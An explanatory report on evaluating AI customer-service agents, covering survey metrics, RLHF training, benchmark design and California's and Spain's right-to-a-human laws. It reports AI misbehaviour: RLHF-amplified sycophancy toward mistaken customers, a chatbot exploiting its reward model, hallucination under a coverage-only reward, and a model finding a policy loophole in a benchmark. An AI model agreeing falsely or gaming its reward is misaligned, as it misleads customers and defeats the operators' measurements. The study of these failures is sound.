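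The score from a survey about the whole journey can fall while the score from a survey about the AI alone rises. In an invented example, an AI agent serves 800 customers with easy problems, who give it a tNPS of 50, and 200 with hard problems, who give it −20. If everyone answers, its score is 36. The company then transfers the 200 hard cases to an overloaded human team, whose tNPS is −40. The AI's score rises to 50, but the score for all 1,000 customers falls to 32. With a well-staffed human team, the same transfers could have raised both scores.

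Silent chats need an audit because the company knows least about them. According to *Closing the Service* (2026), companies typically use a simple rule of thumb to decide when a silent chat is over. Castellanos, Daw and colleagues (2024) described how a long time limit makes the service less efficient, while a short one cuts off customers who are still there. If the company counts silence as success, a short limit can also cause a chat to be recorded as resolved while the customer is still looking for an order number.

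Experts don't have to read every silent chat. A classifier like the one Castellanos and colleagues built for customers waiting in a queue could pick out likely abandonments, though a company would have to retrain it for conversations with a bot. The experts would need a random sample of the remaining chats, in case the classifier missed something. They also need the customer's records, which T-Tech's assessors had, because a transcript can't show whether the company paid a promised bonus.

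An audit that finds no serious errors can still miss rare ones. If experts read 300 chats and find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the usual upper limit is 3 divided by the number of chats read. For a company with 100,000 silent chats a month, that could mean 1,000 customers with a serious problem.

Reporting results by type of problem would have shown the weak point in Nubank's figures immediately. Its five agents were on average 9.6 points behind the human experts, but the debt agent was 23.6 behind, and people who can't repay a loan have more to lose than people who want a product explained. The company should classify each problem from the customer's first message, before the AI can affect it. It should also expect some false alarms. With 20 independent categories and no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant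 at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

### What happens when AI learns from customers' approval?

A company can also use these signals to train the AI. Training optimizes for them far more strongly than a manager reading a monthly report does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the AI learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

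*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically analyses the risk of sycophancy, which it defines as the tendency to endorse a false belief revealed in the user's prompt. In customer support, this could mean agreeing with a customer who wrongly thinks a ticket is refundable.

RLHF usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving too far from the original model. If agreeing with a mistaken customer scores *d* higher than correcting them, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(d/β). Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time before training, so the odds are 0.25. With *d* = 1 and β = 0.5, the odds become 0.25 × e² = 1.85, and the model agrees 65% of the time.

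The same calculation shows how much the timing of the rating matters. If customers rated the answers after the company had refused the refund, they might prefer the one that had corrected them. If that made *d* = −1, the model would agree with them only about 3% of the time. Whether training on approval makes an AI more sycophantic therefore depends on whether people prefer agreement when they give the rating.

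When a chatbot is trained too far against a reward model, its scores can rise while people use it less, as the developers of one social chatbot have reported. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) follows 15 versions of their chatbot, which is based on Meta's Llama 3.1. They trained it to be engaging and tested new versions on randomly chosen users. On users' conversations, the reward model rated version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of cases, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But among people who used the chatbot at all, the amount of use fell by 2.9%.

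On a separate set of internal conversations, the reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have been a warning. The developers now treat a large gap between the two figures, or a preference rate above 65%, as a sign that the model is exploiting the reward. A support team could likewise be suspicious when its score improves unusually fast. However, *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't show that people benefited when engagement rose, and in customer support longer conversations are often worse.

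### Training an agent on facts it can check

T-Tech tried a different kind of reward for an agent that answers questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The researchers divided 2,760 replies from human operators into 8,680 factual claims and could fully verify only 74.8% of them from the documents and records available to the agent. This was a reason not to train the agent to copy the operators, which would have been the obvious approach.

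A manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected, so the one-quarter figure doesn't mean that a quarter of what the operators wrote was false. The operators often knew things the agent couldn't see, such as details in a customer's file. An agent that copied the operators would learn to state such details without looking them up.

The researchers therefore rewarded individual claims. Precision, *p*, measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its claims. Coverage, *c*, measures how much of the operator's verified information the answer includes. Leaving aside some bonuses and penalties, the reward was

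R = p(0.3 + 0.7c).

An answer that includes everything the operator said but has evidence for only half of its claims scores 0.5. One that has evidence for all of its claims but includes only half of what the operator said scores 0.65. If the reward were coverage alone, the first answer would score 1 and the second 0.5.

In tests on 500 past conversations, the choice of reward strongly affected the agent. One AI judge checked whether each text answer contained a hallucination, defined as an unsupported claim, a distortion of the evidence or a violation of a response rule. Another checked whether the answer addressed the customer's need.

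| Reward | Answers flagged for hallucinations | Responses that addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Imitating operators' style | 23.5% | 72.4% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% |

A company that looked only at whether responses addressed the customer's need would have chosen the agent that hallucinated most. If precision were the only measure, the agent could avoid errors by saying little. Early versions of the agent nearly stopped consulting the bank's documents, so the researchers added a small bonus for finding the relevant passages. Doubling that bonus made hallucinations more common, perhaps because the agent could then earn a high score with a weaker answer.

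The judge used for the style reward agreed well with human raters (kappa 0.63) but measured the wrong thing. It favored answers that followed the structure and tone of good operator replies, and it rated the style-trained agent above the final one in 74.2% of decided comparisons. With real customers, the style-trained agent closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent. Experts found critical errors in 2.8% of the style-trained agent's conversations and 0.9% of the final agent's.

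T-Tech then compared the final agent with its old scripted bot for eight days, assigning customers at random. Each group had about 17,500 conversations.

| | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| At least one consultation error (expert review) | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average CSAT, from 1 to 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 (not a significant difference) |
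| Customers who answered the survey | 10.1% | 8.8% |

The error rates come from 747 interactions. The assessors didn't know which system had produced each one, and an error usually counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category. These error rates are much stronger evidence than a satisfaction score, by which the new agent would have seemed no better than the old bot. Ratings on Taobao also failed to match customers' behaviour. They fell, but repeat contacts did not change significantly.

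Most of the improvement came from the new agent taking fewer actions unrelated to what the customer needed, which fell from 17.1% of interactions to 1.5%. Advice unrelated to the customer's needs rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. That increase could be due to chance, but the study doesn't show that the agent's advice became more relevant.

The test compared the agent with a scripted bot, so it doesn't show whether the agent made fewer errors than people would have. T-Tech had also improved the agent's documents and tools, and the test can't separate their effect from the new reward's. The agent answered questions about one programme in one language and could not change anything in a customer's account. After the launch, assessors found errors in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations. This isn't necessarily a decline, because the mix of questions may have changed, but it is a reason to keep checking after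 a successful test.

### Do support benchmarks measure help or obedience?

Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Of the 84 papers that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reviewed, only 15% measured both technical performance and how people fared. τ-bench, a widely used customer support benchmark from 2024, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, while the tested agent looks up orders or bookings and changes them according to a written policy. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the final database is identical to the one correct result and its replies contain any required text.

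The correct result is often a refusal, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, or about 26 of the 165 tasks. A real customer would have received no reply in any of those tasks.

Later benchmarks have fixed only part of this. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task in the successor, τ²-bench, requires the agent either to refuse or to act correctly. The grading also includes statements about what happened in the conversation. *J-tau* (2026) reports that the revised benchmark still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have more than one correct result, and that its way of combining scores overestimates some models.

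A test of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, shows how obeying a policy can differ from helping the customer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes a simulated customer who wanted to reschedule a flight but whose basic economy ticket could not be changed under the airline's policy. The policy did allow cabin upgrades, so the model proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight, as the rules for the higher class permitted.

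The benchmark counted this as a failure because the expected response was a refusal. It was a good solution for a customer willing to pay for the upgrade, but the airline might see it as a loophole. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent every route to a change. A score based on policy can therefore fall because the agent is too helpful or because the company wrote its rules badly.

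Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench. The participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it marked as passes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The agent passed 63.6% of tasks with human customers, so if "successful" means the same in the 70.6% and 33% figures, the benchmark and the customers agreed no more often than they would by chance (kappa of about −0.04).

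The customers may have been wrong. Someone may call a conversation a success after getting a refund the policy forbids or believing a false answer. The customers were also playing a role and had no money at stake. Still, the result shows that a benchmark score is a very poor guide to how satisfied customers would be with the outcome.

Simulated customers also make the tests easier. The agent passed up to 77.8% of tasks with some of them. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely expressed anger. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey afterwards, it gave far more favourable answers than people did about using the agent again, though slightly stricter ones about whether the task had been completed.

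Some newer benchmarks measure more than whether an agent follows the rules. *DRIP-R* (2026) uses ambiguous retail policies and scores the customer's interest and the company's interest separately, so developers can see whom an agent favours. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, some simulated customers reveal little unless the agent asks specific questions, and become less responsive when it repeats itself.

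*PersonaChatBench* (2026) varies how customers talk and how they react to a refusal, but it still grades customer service on whether the agent handled the case according to policy. An agent can therefore get a perfect score by applying an unfair policy to every customer.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulations for broad comparisons and then asking people to complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Developers could check whether the agent that performs best in simulations also performs best with people. A company could run this test before launch, when wrong answers don't yet affect customers.

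## Do legal rights to reach a human repair the problem?

A legal right to reach a person repairs only part of the problem. It helps customers who know that a bot has failed them, but not those who believe its wrong answer. The person who picks up may also have no power to help. California and Spain have each passed such a law. Spain's law requires companies to measure their service and pay for a yearly audit of the results. California's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require companies to keep records of waiting times.

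### What California's act requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) lists it among six bills about everyday annoyances. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide, and protects customers whose account address is in California. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), such a business must:

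- never present a chatbot as a person, and disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable customer would probably be misled
- let customers ask for a person with a simple command, menu option or spoken request during its regular business hours
- make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day
- make a good-faith effort to keep each later hold under 15 minutes and all waiting under an hour
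- display its customer service phone number on its website, if it sells online and has a phone service.

The act lets a company offer an appointment instead of having a human answer within 15 minutes, so Doctorow overstates it when he writes that a human "must pick up within 15 minutes or less". One bank customer in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's report had a credit card payment due the same day, so an appointment the next day would have come too late.

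A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" intended to achieve compliance. Emergencies and unforeseen problems also excuse it. The 15-minute target doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and the act doesn't cover free services.

It also exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, lines reserved for other businesses, and telephone and water services that comply with the state's own service rules. Doctorow lists utilities in general as exempt, but its text doesn't name electricity or gas companies.

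Only public prosecutors can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each one after that, but the act doesn't specify whether each customer who waits too long is a separate violation. If 10,000 customers wait too long and each counts separately, the maximum is almost $100 million. If they count as a single violation, it is $5,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every five minutes.

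### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature in 2026.

| Version | Time to reach a person | Total time on hold | Maximum penalty | Records or complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January (statement of intent) | 5 minutes | No total given | None given | "Tracking mechanisms" |
| 19 March | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | $10,000 per violation, if there is a pattern | A process for complaints |
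| 14 April | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes | 1 hour | $10,000 per violation | No duty |
| Enacted, 28 September | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment | 1 hour | $5,000, then $10,000 | No duty |

*AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the April version, states that the good-faith wording significantly reduced the burden on businesses. In June, legislators added the protection for companies with commercially reasonable standards, halved the penalty for a first violation and removed the Attorney General's power to issue detailed regulations.

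The bill's rules on appointments also changed. The April version let customers choose to make one. The 10 June version let businesses offer one instead of a quick connection, as long as it was within about an hour, and two weeks later that limit was extended to one business day. The April version also required companies to tell customers how long they would probably wait, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final act does not.

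### Supporters and opponents

In January, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) introduced the bill as a way out of "endless phone holds or frustrating AI chatbot loops". Its sponsor, the union Communications Workers of America District 9, argued that customers got stuck with scripted answers or lost their connection before anyone had helped them, and that the spread of AI without protections could displace workers.

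The registered supporters were mostly unions and included no consumer association. The union's interest in jobs doesn't make its complaints about service wrong. But the act may protect few jobs in California, because it counts any employee, contractor or representative as a customer service agent, wherever that person works.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the business opposition. CalChamber (2026) objected that the March version of the bill would raise costs, put agents under stress and cover even free services. Legislators then limited the bill to paid services, extended the time limit and dropped a requirement that online companies offer phone support. In June, CalChamber still opposed the bill, arguing that it could make service worse and more expensive.

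Under the enacted text, a large company owes its customers access to a person whether or not it has a chatbot, so removing the chatbot would not remove the duty. The text therefore doesn't support the objection from InternetWorks, a group of online companies, that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties towards all of them and so discourage useful AI. InternetWorks and the Chamber also warned that time limits would push agents to hurry, which is harder to dismiss.

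*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, points out that the five-minute version of the bill would not have required companies to log their response times, so the Attorney General would have had to prove violations from complaints alone. Legislators later removed the complaint process as well, so the criticism applies even more strongly to the final act.

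The foundation proposed judging companies on whether they resolved customers' problems, regardless of whether a person or an AI did the work. That standard is closer to the customer outcome, but the law would have to define a resolution. If the definition included assumed resolutions, a company could comply by frustrating customers until they gave up.

Legislative staff mostly sided with the bill's supporters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) states that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them", though it also stresses that the bill doesn't prohibit them. As evidence of that dislike, it cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. But only 16% of that group, about 13% of all respondents, said they would wait 11 minutes or more, so the 15-minute target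 is longer than most of them said they would wait.

### Spain's three-minute rule

Spain published Law 10/2025 on 27 December 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Publicación de la Ley de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, 2025). In January, Palá Laguna's *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras* (2026) described the law as already in force. The law's preamble mentions a six-month period for companies to adapt. The law also helps Spain meet a commitment in its EU recovery plan to set quality standards for customer service and check them through audits.

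The official text, published by BOE (2025), the state gazette, is stricter than California's act in most respects.

| | California | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million | Basic services such as energy and transport, and other consumer businesses with at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million |
| Time to reach a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Under three minutes "on average" for 95% of requests |
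| If the first person doesn't help | Limits on further waiting | A supervisor or quality department, during the same call or later that working day |
| Training for agents | Not required | Required, including for people who design automated systems |
| Who has to prove their case | The prosecutor | The company |

Banks and telecommunications companies follow their own sectors' rules first, so the general law applies to them only where those rules leave gaps.

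Spain's three-minute standard can be read in two ways. Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente en la normativa de protección* (2026) takes it to mean that at least 95% of customers must reach a person within three minutes. But the wording could also mean that the average wait among 95% of customers must be under three minutes. Suppose that of 100 customers, 70 wait one minute, 25 wait eight minutes and 5 wait an hour. Leaving out the slowest five, the average is

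(70 × 1 + 25 × 8) / 95 = 2.8 minutes.

The company would pass under the second reading, although 30% of its customers waited longer than three minutes.

The law blocks some other ways of improving the figures. A phone call doesn't count as answered if the system won't let the caller explain the problem and ask for a person, and a company can't cut callers off because they have waited too long. Customers can also ask for a person at any point in a conversation with a bot.

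Spanish legislators blamed human service as well as machines. The law's preamble, published in the BOE, describes complaints from customers who had to call repeatedly and spoke to staff who sometimes lacked training and contradicted each other. The law therefore also covers what happens after someone answers. Customer service must allow people to get a refund when they are legally entitled to one. Companies have 15 working days to resolve a complaint, or five if they charged the customer wrongly, according to *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* by Kiwa, a certification company that sells services to businesses that have to comply.

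### Other laws and proposals

California already had a narrower rule for food delivery, AB 578, which became law on 6 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB578*, 2025). Restaurant Dive reports that delivery platforms must promptly connect a customer to a person if automation can't deal with the problem. A platform could argue that its bot had dealt with the problem. AB 1609 avoids this argument because the customer only has to ask for a person.

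The United States has no equivalent federal law. President Joe Biden criticised customer service "doom loops" in 2024. In 2025 two senators proposed that agents disclose immediately whether they were AI and where they were located, and that customers then be able to ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States. In June 2026 the California Senate Judiciary Committee said the federal efforts had so far failed. China's national standard for AI customer service, in force since September, is only a recommendation.

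### What companies must record

Because California's act doesn't require companies to record or publish waiting times, outsiders will have no regular figures to check. A company may still keep records to show that it acted in good faith, and prosecutors may be able to obtain them during an investigation.

Customers can keep screenshots of chats, but phone calls are harder to document. Doctorow notes that recording a call without the other side's consent is illegal in California, so a customer who records one as evidence could get into legal trouble.

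Spanish companies must have a system for measuring the quality of their service, keep its documentation available to the authorities, and pay accredited auditors to check the published measurements every year. Management Solutions (2026), a consulting firm, lists these requirements, along with publication and penalties, as the law's means of control.

However, an audit can confirm a misleading number. This happened at the US Social Security Administration, which counts many callbacks as a wait of zero. A Californian company could count appointments the same way, because the act doesn't define how to calculate an average wait.

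Spain also requires companies to give each complaint a reference number so that customers can track it. If a company used these numbers to link later calls and emails to the original problem, it could count repeat contacts across all its channels. That count would be a better indicator of customers' outcomes than waiting times.

### Will companies manage the wait instead of the problem?

It is reasonable to regulate waiting time, because customers lose that time whatever happens next. But once prosecutors or auditors check it, companies have a reason to reduce it by any available method.

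Suppose ten agents spend ten minutes on each customer. They can serve 60 people an hour, but 72 ask for help. After 75 minutes, 15 people are waiting, and the next caller faces a 15-minute wait. The company could keep the queue from growing in several ways:

- hire two more agents
- cut the average call to 8 minutes and 20 seconds
- give 12 customers an hour an appointment for the next day, if it expects that day to be quieter
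- fix the faults that cause 12 of the calls.

All four would help the company meet California's target. Fixing the faults is best for customers, because they no longer need to call, while shorter calls could leave more problems unsolved. The business groups described this risk, and it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks. However, the act limits waiting time, not the length of calls, so a company with enough staff need not rush them.

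A company could also answer quickly with agents who can't do much. California's definition of an agent doesn't require any authority, so someone who can only read out the refund policy would qualify. Doctorow argues that many human agents already have to follow scripts that rarely solve the customer's problem. Agents at the Indian call centre that Dukes and Zhu describe could not give refunds, yet reaching one of them within 15 minutes would have met the target.

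A customer could wait 15 minutes for the first person and another 15 for each of three transfers without exceeding the one-hour limit. The act doesn't specify whether waits on separate calls about the same problem count towards that hour. Spain's right to a supervisor offers more protection here, though a supervisor may also refuse to help.

Customers also have to know they need a person. Jake Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee on the day the chatbot gave him a wrong answer and still didn't discover the mistake, so a right to human service would not have prevented his loss. It would have helped the Taobao customer who had to argue with the AI over a missing 55 yuan more.

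Software vendors are already preparing for the California rule. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to people into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. Zendesk's clients still have to pay the person who takes over.

Nobody can know the act's effects before it comes into force. Researchers could later compare how many of a company's customers in California and in other states had their problems solved, and how many had to come back, before and after 1 January 2027. If the company introduces the same new service in every state, this comparison would show no difference even if the act had helped customers across the country. Researchers would also need data from before the change, which the act doesn't require any company to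 keep.
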